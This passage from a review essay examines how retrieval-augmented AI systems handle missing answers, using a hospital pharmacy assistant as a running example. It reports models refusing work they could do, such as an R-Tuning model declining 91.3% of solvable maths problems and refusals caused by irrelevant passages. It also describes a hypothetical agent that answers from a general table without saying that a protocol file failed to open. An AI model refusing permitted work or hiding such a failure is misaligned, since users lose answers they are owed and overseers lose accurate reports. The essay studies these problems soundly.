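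Whether the fallback starts depends heavily on the program that recognises entities. Wang also tried a crude one that accepts any capitalised word, presumably including the "What" at the start of a question. It left only 0.5% of HotpotQA questions, and none in the other datasets, without an entity, so the fallback would hardly ever start. Yet average recall works out the same as before the fallback was added, because the entities it found were often useless as starting points.

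*Enhancing LLMs with Context-Specific Knowledge for Mitigating Misinformation in SMEs* (Islam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers small businesses' cybersecurity questions using facts stored in a graph. A language model turns each question into a query with entity types, a relation and keywords. If the query returns no facts, the program removes the type restrictions and matches keywords loosely. If that also fails, it collects facts from a broad search of the graph. The model then answers from up to 25 facts, whichever search found them.

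In the pharmacy, a strict query would ask for meropenem's dose in continuous dialysis. Loose matching might accept "haemodialysis", which usually means short sessions several times a week and calls for a different dose. The system would then retrieve a dose that is correct for a different treatment. A system that relaxes queries should therefore record which search condition it dropped and state it in the answer.

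Islam and colleagues did not measure the effect of relaxing queries. Their graph system's results scored 0.23 to 0.24 for relevance to the question, compared with 0.94 for ordinary embedding search. Loose queries may have contributed, but the graph was built from only 31 documents and had few links, which could also explain the gap.

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Enhanced Heterogeneous Graph RAG for Academic Question Answering*, use a score instead of waiting for an empty result. Their system answers questions about authors, papers and venues. For a question *q* and the retrieved part of the graph *G*, the score is

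$$S(q,G)=\alpha\,\text{Cov}(q,G)+(1-\alpha)\,\text{Rel}(q,G)$$

Cov is the share of the question's entities found in *G*, and Rel is the average similarity between the question and the items in *G*. If *S* is below a threshold, the program adds neighbouring items, at most twice. It then checks the model's answer against the graph. If the answer fails, the model rewrites it up to twice or the system signals uncertainty.

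The system answered 76.7% of questions correctly on one academic graph and 73.4% on another, about 3 points above the best rival on each. Jia and colleagues do not report how often the score triggered an expansion. They generated every question from facts in the graph, so the graph always contained the answer.

Such a score could fail on the nurse's question. If the graph contains both "meropenem" and "continuous dialysis", Cov is 1. With equal weights and a Rel of 0.7, the score is 0.85, which would pass a threshold of 0.8 even though the dose is missing. If the score did trigger an expansion, the extra items might be less similar to the question, which would lower Rel and make the evidence look worse.

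### False statements that nothing exists

A search that returns too little can also lead to a false answer of "none". *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) describes this failure in a system that answers questions about US companies' regulatory filings. The model writes a database query and answers from the rows the query returns.

Suppose a user asks for the subsidiaries of three companies, and the model limits its query to 50 rows. If the first company has 600 subsidiaries, it can fill all 50 rows. The results then include nothing about the other two companies, and the model confidently reports that they have no subsidiaries or do not exist. This is likely in the data because 62 companies list more than 500 subsidiaries each, and one lists 2,780.

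In Amin's fix, the model only identifies the companies, with one row for each. A fixed query, written by the developer, then looks up each company separately and returns its number of subsidiaries and up to 12 of their names, so a large company can no longer crowd a small one out of the results. The prompt also includes an instruction to treat these results as authoritative, so that the model does not take a cut-off list as proof of absence.

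As a second safeguard, the program raises the row limit to 2,000 on every query the model writes, then keeps at most six rows per company and 48 in total. Both safeguards were in place during the published test, and Amin does not report how often the error occurred without them. The test found six confident falsehoods in 180 attempts, but those came from mixing up people who shared a surname.

Other faults led to similar errors. One query returned 2,000 names without company identifiers, so the fixed query could not run and the system again answered that none existed. The program now asks the model to rewrite such a query. In another case, the database picked the nearest passages before applying the company filter, so it returned none of the eight passages requested, although 164 matched.

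Even a complete query may not prove that no subsidiary exists, because US rules let companies leave minor ones off their lists. The system can safely report only that the filing lists none.

In a pharmacy this failure could be worse than a fabricated dose. If a nurse asks which of a patient's three drugs interact with an antibiotic, one drug's long list of interactions could push the other two drugs' lists out of the search results. An answer of "No interactions recorded" for those two would then look like the result of a check, and the nurse would have no reason to call a pharmacist.

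### When the model's memory hides a failed search

The opposite problem arises when the search fails but the answer is right. TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) tested this in *TRIAGE* with 96 artificial questions about how two or more entities in a knowledge graph are related. They ran each question through five search methods, for a total of 480 runs, and had the model Mistral Small 3.2 write the answers. The table groups the runs by how many of the question's entities appeared in the retrieved part of the graph.

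| Question's entities retrieved | Runs | All the answer's entities retrieved | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 70 | 44.3% | 77.1% |
| At least half, but not all | 165 | 45.5% | 84.2% |
| All | 245 | 98.4% | 91.4% |

In the first two rows, about 193 answers were correct but only about 106 runs had retrieved everything in the expected answer, so at least 87 correct answers came without complete evidence. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues attribute this to the model's parametric knowledge. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because an answer counted as correct if it contained any one expected answer, whereas the evidence had to include all the entities. The test is also small, and its runs are not independent because each question appears five times.

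A developer who looked only at the answers would see accuracy of 77% or more and might conclude that the search worked. A hospital could make this mistake by testing its assistant on common drugs, whose doses appear in so many published texts that the model could answer from memory even if the search were broken. The failure would show up later, on a question about the hospital's own protocol. Developers can guard against this by also running the test questions without any documents. Questions that the model still answers correctly are of little use for testing the search.

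TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues propose three checks that a program can make before the model writes anything. It asks whether the question's entities exist in the graph, whether the search retrieved them, and whether a path connects them in the retrieved part. The first failure suggests what to do next:

- If the entities are not in the graph, the question is probably outside its scope, and more searching there will not help.
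- If the graph has them but the search missed them, a wider search might find them.
- If the search retrieved them without a connection, a method that follows paths through the graph might supply one.

These checks are a more useful trigger than an empty result because they distinguish a retrieval miss from a missing subject, but they cannot confirm that the answer is present. For example, the graph could contain "meropenem" and "continuous dialysis", connected through "kidney failure", and a question about dosing would pass all three checks even if the graph contained no dose.

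### Choosing another source and labelling it

When the knowledge base has no answer, the next step should depend on the kind of question. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026, *EJAI*) wrote this rule into the prompt for an assistant that helps US residents examine the effects of proposed data centres. The assistant uses county statistics, 107 documents and 44 public comments. If these cannot answer a broad question about a concept, a fallback agent may give a short answer from general knowledge. If the question is about a particular place, the agent must not guess and must say that information is missing. If in doubt, the agent asks the user to clarify.

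They tested the system by withholding a type of evidence that a question needed. It acknowledged the gap in 32 of 33 cases. In the other case, it defined "carbon-free energy" from general knowledge. The prompt allows roughly this, and the interface labels such answers as general knowledge. The test was small, and a notice at the end of an answer counted as acknowledging the gap, though it helps only people who read that far.

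The same rule would suit the pharmacy. The assistant could explain from general knowledge that dialysis removes some drugs from the blood, but it could not give a dose. For the dose, the possible sources carry different risks:

| Source | What it could give the nurse | Main risk | Can the nurse check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | A published dose | The page is old, unreliable or about different patients | Yes, by opening and judging the page |
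| Model's memory | A general explanation, or a remembered dose | The dose is wrong and has no source | Only by finding another source |
| Pharmacist | A decision about this patient | Delay, and less time for other work | Yes, by asking for the reasons |

For drug doses, the model's own memory is the weakest of these sources, because Xiong and colleagues' models could answer few drug-label questions without the label. Searching the web is safer if the hospital limits the search to references that its pharmacists have approved. The Lisbon doctors' success with online clinical resources suggests that such a list could cover many questions. The remaining questions should go to a pharmacist, although none of the experiments in this section measured how much time and work that would take.

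Labels let the nurse see which source an answer came from. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues label official documents, company reports, advocacy material, academic papers and residents' testimony separately, because the people who produce them have different interests. A hospital could do the same for its own protocols, approved references, the open web and general knowledge.

A label can be wrong, though. In the same test, the retrieved evidence supported 126 of 128 factual claims, but only 114 had support from a source cited in the same sentence. When the researchers told the model to argue as a company executive, it also added claims found in none of the sources, such as that data centres cool their equipment with recycled water.

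Having the program attach the source is safer than relying on the model to remember it. In Amin's graph, every link includes the number of the filing that supports it. The graph system never gave a correct answer without a citation in 60 attempts, whereas the database-query system did so 10 times and embedding search 12 times. However, the citation proves only that the model received the filing, and the model may still have taken the answer from memory.

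### When to stop searching

Most of these systems stop after a fixed number of attempts. Jia and colleagues allow two expansions and Amin allows one rewritten query, mainly to limit time and cost. Stopping is also safer, because each new search may find a missed passage but also gives the system another chance to mistake a closely related passage for an answer.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has declined to answer the roughly 150 questions that were retrieval misses and all 200 questions with absent answers. Each further search recovers a third of the remaining misses, which the assistant then answers correctly. Each search also leads it to fabricate answers to 5% of the absent-answer questions it has not yet answered. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the easiest misses are recovered first.

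| Further search | Correct answers gained | Fabricated answers added | Worth making if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Second | 33 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Third | 22 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 15 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

Here *c* is again the number of correct answers needed to make up for one wrong answer, and declining scores 0. At *c* = 3, the assistant should stop after two further searches. At *c* = 9, it should make none unless the hospital can lower the 5% rate. Cutting that rate to 1% would make the first three searches worthwhile at *c* = 9, so the pharmacy would gain more from better judgement of the evidence than from a higher search limit.

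## Experiments on whether models notice that the answer is missing

To judge evidence better, a model has to recognise when the passages it is given do not contain the answer. Researchers test this by giving a model a question with inadequate text and recording whether it declines to answer. The results depend heavily on what makes the text inadequate.

### Sufficient and insufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the study that Rashtchian and Juan later described. The models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the method is still useful.

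They define a context *C* as sufficient for a question *Q* if some answer *A′* is plausible given the information in *C*. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a program can run it while the system is in use. The definition also allows *A′* to be false, as with the outdated page on food allergens.

Under the definition, a text is insufficient if answering the question requires guessing missing information. For example, a text that states only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text also states that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient.

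To label large datasets, Joren and colleagues wrote a prompt that has Gemini 1.5 Pro list the smaller questions that lead to an answer, work through them using the text, and then label the context as sufficient or insufficient. For the meropenem question, one smaller question might be whether any passage gives a dose of this drug for patients on this kind of dialysis.

They tested this checker on 115 difficult cases that people had labelled. Many of the insufficient texts mentioned the person or thing in the question. With one worked example in its prompt, the checker was right 93% of the time. It judged four insufficient texts sufficient and four sufficient texts insufficient. Without the example, it was right 87% of the time. A method that searched the text for the known correct answer was right 81% of the time, even though a working system wouldn't have that answer.

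With only 115 cases, the checker's true accuracy could plausibly be from 87% to 96%. The earlier pharmacy calculation assumed 93%. At 87%, the check would let through 26 of the 200 questions with missing answers instead of 14, and stop 104 of the 800 answerable questions instead of 56.

### Declining with and without documents

Joren and colleagues found that models declined less often once they had documents to read:

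| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

They suggest that any text may make a model more confident. These figures are weak evidence for that, because a model with documents should decline less often. Gemini declined 100% of the time without documents on FreshQA, which was sensible because the answers to FreshQA's questions change over time. The supplied documents were sufficient for 77.4% of those questions, so a model that answered exactly those would decline 22.6% of the time, close to Gemini's 18.6%. The three rows also seem to come from different datasets, since GPT-4o answered about 79% of the FreshQA questions correctly with documents and so cannot have declined 31% of them.

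The 115 labelled cases give a clearer picture, because they separate adequate text from inadequate text:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
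| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Every model declined to answer in at least half of the cases where the sources were insufficient, but 15% to 40% of the responses were wrong answers. On larger datasets, especially those with questions that combine several facts, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined.

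Suppose the pharmacy's search found sufficient text for all 800 answerable questions. At these rates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would give about 705 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, and GPT-4o would give about 706 correct and 132 wrong. GPT-4o was far better at avoiding wrong answers when the text was insufficient, but it made so many mistakes with sufficient text that Claude would do better overall. GPT-4o would have ranked higher on a test of unanswerable questions alone. However, the text was insufficient in only 52 cases, so chance could account for part of the difference.

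### Correct answers from insufficient text

On the larger datasets, the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think that parametric knowledge explains most of this, because the models could answer many of the same questions without any documents. But some correct answers remained after they removed those questions, and they give several other reasons:

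- A yes/no question gives a guess a 50% chance, and a choice between two bands is no harder.
- The text may supply one link in a chain while the model remembers the rest. For example, a passage lists the actresses in a film, and the model recalls which part one of them played in a television series.
- The model may guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous question.
- The checker may have mislabelled the context, or the program that grades answers may have made a mistake.

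The share depends on the questions. In the 115 labelled cases, models were right on only 8% to 23% of those with insufficient context.

A system that declines whenever the checker finds the context insufficient therefore loses some correct answers. That loss matters more in a quiz than in a pharmacy, where a correct dose from memory is less useful than one from a protocol that the nurse can check. A yes/no guess is worth giving only if *c* is below 1.

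Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. To measure confidence, they asked closed models for their two most likely answers, with a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were correct. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then used the confidence and the label to predict whether an answer was wrong, and the system declined to answer when the risk was too high. For speed, they took the label from a smaller checker, which had been right on 88% of the labelled cases.

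Compared with confidence alone, the combination raised selective accuracy by 2% to 10%. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5 points at about 70% coverage. If a system answered 700 of 1,000 questions, a 5-point gain would make 35 more of those answers correct. The label did not help for Gemma on Musique, another multi-hop set, where the label's regression weight was zero. After being trained to reply "I don't know", Mistral 7B, a small model, declined less often than before.

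### Spotting a defect and naming it

Text can fail to support an answer even when it covers the right subject. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, took questions that leading models had answered well and damaged the question or its documents in controlled ways. Their 176 kinds of edit fall into six groups:

| Defect | How it might look in the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Missing information | The protocol no longer includes the dose |
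| Contradiction | Two passages give different doses |
| Ambiguity | "MS" could mean either of two drugs |
| False premise | The nurse asks about tablets of a drug that comes only as an injection |
| Wrong level of detail | The nurse asks for the ward's average dose, but the text covers two patients |
| Opinion or prediction | The nurse asks which drug is nicer to work with, but the text gives only doses |

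Each edit comes in three strengths. At the lowest, the question is still answerable and the model being tested should answer it. At the other two, the model should decline and choose the right reason from a list. Four language models wrote the edits and kept only those that all four approved. A human expert then checked 180 edits from each of the two tests and accepted 93.1% from one and 88.3% from the other.

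In the first test, which has one passage per question, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy, at 73.0%. In the second, which has ten passages per question, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.1%. A refusal counts as correct only if the model also gives the right reason, so a model that scored below 50% may still have refused at least half of the defective questions.

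Muhamed and colleagues treat detection (knowing when to decline) and categorisation (knowing why) as separate skills. In the single-passage test, GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the time, but its accuracy in naming the reason was 54.1%. It also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions all contained a mild defect, so its rate of wrongly declining was probably lower on undamaged text.

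When a nurse asks about a dose, detecting the problem matters more for immediate safety than identifying its cause, because a refusal with the wrong reason still keeps a made-up dose from reaching a patient. The reason matters for what happens next. If the dose is missing, the nurse should call a pharmacist. If two protocols contradict each other, someone also needs to correct the files. If the question is ambiguous, the nurse can rephrase it.

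Missing information was the easiest defect for the models to identify, which is encouraging for the meropenem question. Part of that success may come from overusing that label, because in the single-passage test the models gave "missing information" as the reason in a quarter of all responses, often when something else was wrong. They almost never recognised the wrong level of detail, a defect that resembles the partial answers that made models less likely to decline in Rayeed and colleagues' experiment.

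Models that rarely missed a defect tended to decline too many answerable questions. The correlation between the two error rates was −0.78 in the single-passage test, so the models seem to have differed largely in how cautious they were. A threshold on their stated confidence would not have helped much in deciding when to decline, because the models gave more than 73% of responses the highest possible confidence, although only 40% to 69% were correct.

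### Requests written for one knowledge base

Muhamed and colleagues supplied the documents directly, so their test did not include the search step. Peng and colleagues tested whole retrieval systems with UAEval4RAG, a program that writes unanswerable requests for any knowledge base. It produces six kinds: requests that lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise, make no sense, need a format (such as images) that the system cannot handle, would cause harm, or ask for something outside the database.

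The out-of-database requests are most like the pharmacy questions whose answers are absent. To create these requests, the program extracts key phrases from the knowledge base, finds recent news articles about them and writes a question from each article. It then searches the knowledge base and keeps the question only if none of the retrieved passages answers it.

With three models from 2023 and 2024, systems handled 77% to 97% of these requests acceptably. They did worst on requests that lacked a detail, handling 17% to 70% of them acceptably by declining, asking for the detail or covering several possibilities. A pharmacy's assistant could therefore usually say that a dose is missing but still answer the paracetamol question without asking when the patient took the last tablet.

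Peng and colleagues also varied the search method, embedding model, re-ranker and rewriting method, and no combination was best on every dataset. In one comparison on TriviaQA, adding GPT-4o as a re-ranker raised the rate of acceptable responses to unanswerable requests from 54.8% to 59.3%, but lowered the rate of correct answers to ordinary questions from 88.0% to 83.6%. On MuSiQue, two otherwise similar systems, one with HyDE and one without, both responded acceptably to 62.8% of unanswerable requests. This is no sign that searching with an invented passage makes a system less likely to decline, though the figure combines all six kinds of unanswerable request.

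The prompt for the final answer had a much larger effect. The table compares the default prompt with two that contain stricter instructions about rejecting requests.

| Prompt | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: unanswerable handled acceptably | MuSiQue: answered | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: unanswerable handled acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 99.2% | 88.0% | 53.2% | 79.6% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
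| Stricter | 98.0% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 59.0% | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| Strictest | 80.0% | 74.8% | 83.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

On TriviaQA, the stricter prompt was better on both answerable and unanswerable questions. On MuSiQue, it gave 5 fewer correct answers and about 16 fewer wrong ones per 100 answerable questions, so it is better on those questions if *c* is above about 0.3. The strictest prompt gave another 28 fewer correct answers per 100 on MuSiQue but only 6 fewer wrong ones, so it improves on the stricter prompt there only if *c* is above 4.7. On unanswerable questions, it did slightly better than the stricter prompt on one dataset and slightly worse on the other.

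To rank systems, Peng and colleagues give correctness a weight of 0.7 and acceptable responses a weight of 0.3, and advise users to choose their own weights. In the pharmacy, with 800 answerable questions and 200 unanswerable ones, their weights would make avoiding one fabricated answer worth about 1.7 correct answers. That is a *c* of about 1.7, which is too low for drug doses.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

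*AbstentionBench* tested whether models that are better at answering questions are also better at recognising unanswerable ones. It used 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog on 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. A response counts as declining if it admits ignorance, points out the problem or gives only a partial answer.

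The Llama 3.1 models, which range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, declined to answer about equally often on average, regardless of size. Performance varied much more between datasets. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never declined when they should have on MediQ, a set of clinical questions. A small model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real.

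Muhamed and colleagues also state in their abstract that size does not help, but their results are mixed. Refusal accuracy rose from 5.1% to 19.3% as the OLMo 2 models grew from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and it roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1. It stayed below 17% for every size of Qwen 1.5. One possible explanation for the gains is that larger models are better at choosing the right reason from a list, which *AbstentionBench* does not require.

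In *AbstentionBench*, two models trained to reason at length before answering declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts or mentioned that something was missing, but the final answer was still definite. Letting the models reason longer generally made them more accurate on reasoning tasks but even less likely to decline. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing.

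Muhamed and colleagues found a smaller effect when they allowed Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which changed its refusal accuracy by less than one point. Together, the two studies suggest that extra reasoning did not solve the problem for the models of 2024 and 2025. They do not show that reasoning necessarily makes models decline less often, because both reasoning models in the *AbstentionBench* comparison were fairly small open models that developers had adapted from ordinary ones. A developer could include unanswerable problems in the training and reward the model for declining them.

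### Partial evidence and confidence

A search that finds part of the answer might be more dangerous than one that finds nothing. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, tested this with 160 MuSiQue questions that each need three facts. Lathkar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer them from ordinary search results plus none, one, two or all three of the facts.

The study's score measures how well the model's confidence predicts the need for a better search. Suppose we pick one question that a graph-based search would have answered better and one that it would not have. The score is the chance that the model sounded more confident on the first. A score of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help predict which question needs the better search, and a higher score means that the model tends to sound more confident on questions that need it.

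| Facts added | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.613 |
| One | 0.656 |
| Two | 0.595 |
| Three | 0.536 |

Lathkar concludes that one confirmed fact commits the model to filling in the rest from memory, but the evidence for this is thin. The score rose by about 0.04 when the model received one fact instead of none, and with 160 questions the standard error of such a score is also about 0.04. The score is also not an error rate, so the study does not show that the model gave more wrong answers after receiving one fact. A program measured confidence by counting hedging phrases and names in the answers.

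The rise did not appear in questions that need two or four facts, although Lathkar's proposed law predicts a weaker rise for four. It did not appear in Llama 3.1 8B either. The fall to 0.536 with all three facts is more convincing. It is also less surprising, because complete evidence should remove the need for a better search.

Lathkar also told the model how many of the facts it had and asked it to express doubt about the rest. Lathkar reports a drop from 0.656 to 0.538, but the first figure is from Claude and the second from GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 0.564 before the instruction, so its score fell by only 0.026. Rayeed and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that partial answers are risky, because it directly measured whether models declined to answer. Lathkar's study adds a reason to suspect the same problem in search agents, which usually collect one fact at a time.

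### Models of late 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year old. The latest scores come from a test of a related skill, declining to answer when the model has no documents and does not remember the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, wrote the test, *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law.

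The test's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, so it sets *c* to 1. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly correct}+\text{declined}}$$

In the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest main score, at 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the most correct answers, at 68%, but a main score of 46. The remaining figures in the table are approximations derived from the published scores.

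| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | +54 | +18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | +46 | −130 |

Claude gives more correct answers than Gemini, but also nearly five times as many wrong ones. Gemini is the better choice once *c* exceeds about 0.5. Using Gemini is better than declining every question until *c* reaches about 13, while for Claude that limit is about 3.

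The best models have improved quickly on this measure. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the lowest hallucination rate in November 2025 was 28%, from Claude 4.5 Haiku, and that the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. Gemini 4 Argon now has a rate of 4%, though the comparison is not exact because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. A low rate does not make a model useful, because a model that knows very little can achieve one by declining almost every question it can't answer. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B as lowest, at 1%.

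These scores measure whether a model declines when it can't recall the answer, but not whether it would notice that five passages about meropenem and dialysis lack the dose, because the test includes no passages that could mislead it. A model that does the first may not do the second. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question when it had no documents, but answered wrongly in 40% of the labelled cases where its documents were insufficient.

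A model that works through a task in many steps also has to tell the user what it could not find. The pharmacy's assistant would fail to do this if it tried to open the dialysis protocol, found that the file was missing, and answered from the general dosing table without saying so.

The program that runs the searches already has a record of each file it failed to open. It can display that record beside the answer, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on the model to report such a failure.

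### What invented questions leave out

Researchers wrote or altered most of the unanswerable questions in these experiments, usually with a language model's help. They therefore know that the answer is missing and can change one thing at a time. Real questions differ from these in ways that could make declining easier or harder.

How researchers remove the answer affects how hard it is to notice that it's missing. Deleting a sentence from a page can leave an obvious gap. A question based on a news story may concern events that the knowledge base barely mentions. Unlike Xiong and colleagues' drug-label questions, the meropenem question contains no unfamiliar term to suggest that the answer is missing.

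Quality checks may also remove the hardest cases. Muhamed and colleagues kept an edit only if all four models approved it, which excludes questions the models disagreed on. Those could include the borderline cases that a pharmacy most needs to test, such as whether a dose for haemodialysis answers a question about continuous dialysis. Muhamed and colleagues also warn that the four models could all miss the same flaw.

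Invented questions are usually complete and stand alone, but a nurse might type "mero dose on filter?" after three messages about the same patient. Peng and colleagues tested only single requests, so they could not measure whether a system would ask a sensible question and then use the reply.

A single score that combines answerable and unanswerable questions will not predict performance at a hospital with a different proportion of each. An average over six kinds of defect has the same problem, because nobody has shown that nurses' questions contain them in equal numbers.

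A hospital could collect real questions from its own logs and have pharmacists mark the ones that its documents do not answer. To measure a fabrication rate of about 5% to within 3 percentage points, it would need roughly 200 unanswered questions. To find that many, the pharmacists would have to review about 1,000 questions if one in five lacks an answer, or about 2,700 if the share is 7.3%, as in the Lisbon doctors' searches.

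## Experiments on thresholds and training that make systems decline

A developer can make a system decline more often by adding a gate, which is a rule outside the language model that blocks some answers, or by training the model itself to decline.

### A similarity cut-off

The simplest way to make a system decline is to require a minimum similarity score. Campi, Pinciroli Vago and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph-based RAG for Energy Efficiency Question Answering*, describe an assistant that answers questions about saving energy and about Italian and Swiss incentives. A language model picks out the entities named in the question, and the assistant compares their embeddings with those of the entities in a knowledge graph. If no entity in the graph scores above a threshold, which they set between 0.5 and 0.75, the assistant replies that it has no results.

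A test of the assistant with *t* at 0.5 used 101 questions in Italian and English. Four experts gave the answers an average validity score of 75.2%. All the questions came from the source websites, so the test could not show whether the gate stops questions that the sources do not answer.

Similarity shows whether two texts have the same topic, not whether one answers the other. The gate would let the nurse's question through at any threshold, because the pharmacy's graph would contain "meropenem" and identical names have a similarity of 1. It would probably stop the question about parking charges. A higher threshold would mainly stop questions worded differently from the documents, so more retrieval misses would end in a refusal.

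*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives an example of this failure. A question asks for Iceland's GDP, and the knowledge graph contains the country's location and nickname but nothing about its economy. The component that controls whether the system answers found a match for Iceland and selected "answer", and the system then generated a made-up figure.

Baidya also built a gate that uses more signals. It declines a question if the best passage's relevance score is below 0.35 and fewer than 30% of the question's main words appear in the passages. This rule would not stop the nurse's question, because nearly every word of it appears in the pharmacy's files. The gate also uses a language model to check whether the passages are enough, but it still declined only 13.3% of the questions it should have.

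### R-Tuning

R-Tuning (Zhang et al., 2024) is an early method that uses fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, to teach a model to decline to answer. The developer finds the training questions that the model gets wrong, then fine-tunes it to reply "I don't know" to those and to answer the rest correctly.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this method in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and treated the question as unknown if none was right. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions without documents. Correct answers fell from 32.1% to 19.9% and wrong ones from 53.1% to 33.5%. This trade-off is worthwhile if *c*, the number of correct answers needed to make up for one wrong one, is above about 0.6.

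The model also began to decline tasks it could do. Before the training, it solved 83.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards, it declined 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%.

### Divide-Then-Align

R-Tuning considers only what the model remembers, but a system with retrieval can also answer from its passages. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, therefore sort the training questions into four groups. They sample answers without passages to find out whether the model knows the answer, and GPT-4o judges whether the passages contain it. For each question they then pair a preferred response with one or more rejected ones:

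| Does the model know the answer? | Do the passages contain it? | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | Wrong answer given with the passages; "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | Wrong answer given with the passages; wrong answer from memory; "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answer given with the passages; wrong answer from memory; the correct answer |

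In the last group they reject even the correct answer, because rewarding an answer without support could encourage guessing.

The training uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response *y*₁ more probable relative to the rejected response *y*₂. For each pair, the loss to be reduced is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\tau\,[\log p(y_1)-\log p(y_2)]\big)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a response, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and τ sets the strength of the effect. With τ at 1, the loss is 0.69 when the two responses are equally probable and 0.11 when the preferred one is nine times as probable. Sun and colleagues add ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Without it, the model declined only 3.5% of the questions in the last group.

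They started from three models that rarely or never declined to answer, which other researchers had fine-tuned to cope with irrelevant passages. They trained each model on 10,000 preference examples and tested it on general-knowledge questions, with three Wikipedia passages per question. The table converts their scores into numbers per 100 questions. "Unsupported" refers to correct answers in the last group, which they do not count as correct.

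| Base model | Correct: before → after | Wrong or unsupported: before → after | Declined after training | Of those, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46 → 42 | 54 → 22 | 36 | 14 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52 → 49 | 48 → 26 | 24 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43 → 46 | 53 → 22 | 32 | 12 |

This trade-off is much better than R-Tuning's. With the smallest model, the training loses about 4 correct answers and avoids 32 wrong or unsupported ones, so it is worthwhile when *c* is above about 0.14. With Llama 3, it produced more correct answers and fewer wrong or unsupported ones.

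Sun and colleagues train the model to give a dose it has memorized even if the passages lack it. A hospital might disagree with this preference, because the nurse would have no source to check. The researchers also tried a version that preferred "I don't know" whenever the passages lacked the answer. It declined 77.3% of the questions in the last group, up from 65.0%. However, its accuracy on questions that only the passages could answer was 41.7%, compared with 52.8% for the full method. These include questions about a hospital's own protocols, so this version would also withhold answers that the hospital wants its staff to have.

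### Over-refusal when the passages are poor

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, examined whether irrelevant passages make a model decline questions it could have answered from memory. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B on questions in Chinese. The model declined none of the questions it could usually answer when it was given no passages, but 35.5% of them when it was given ten irrelevant ones.

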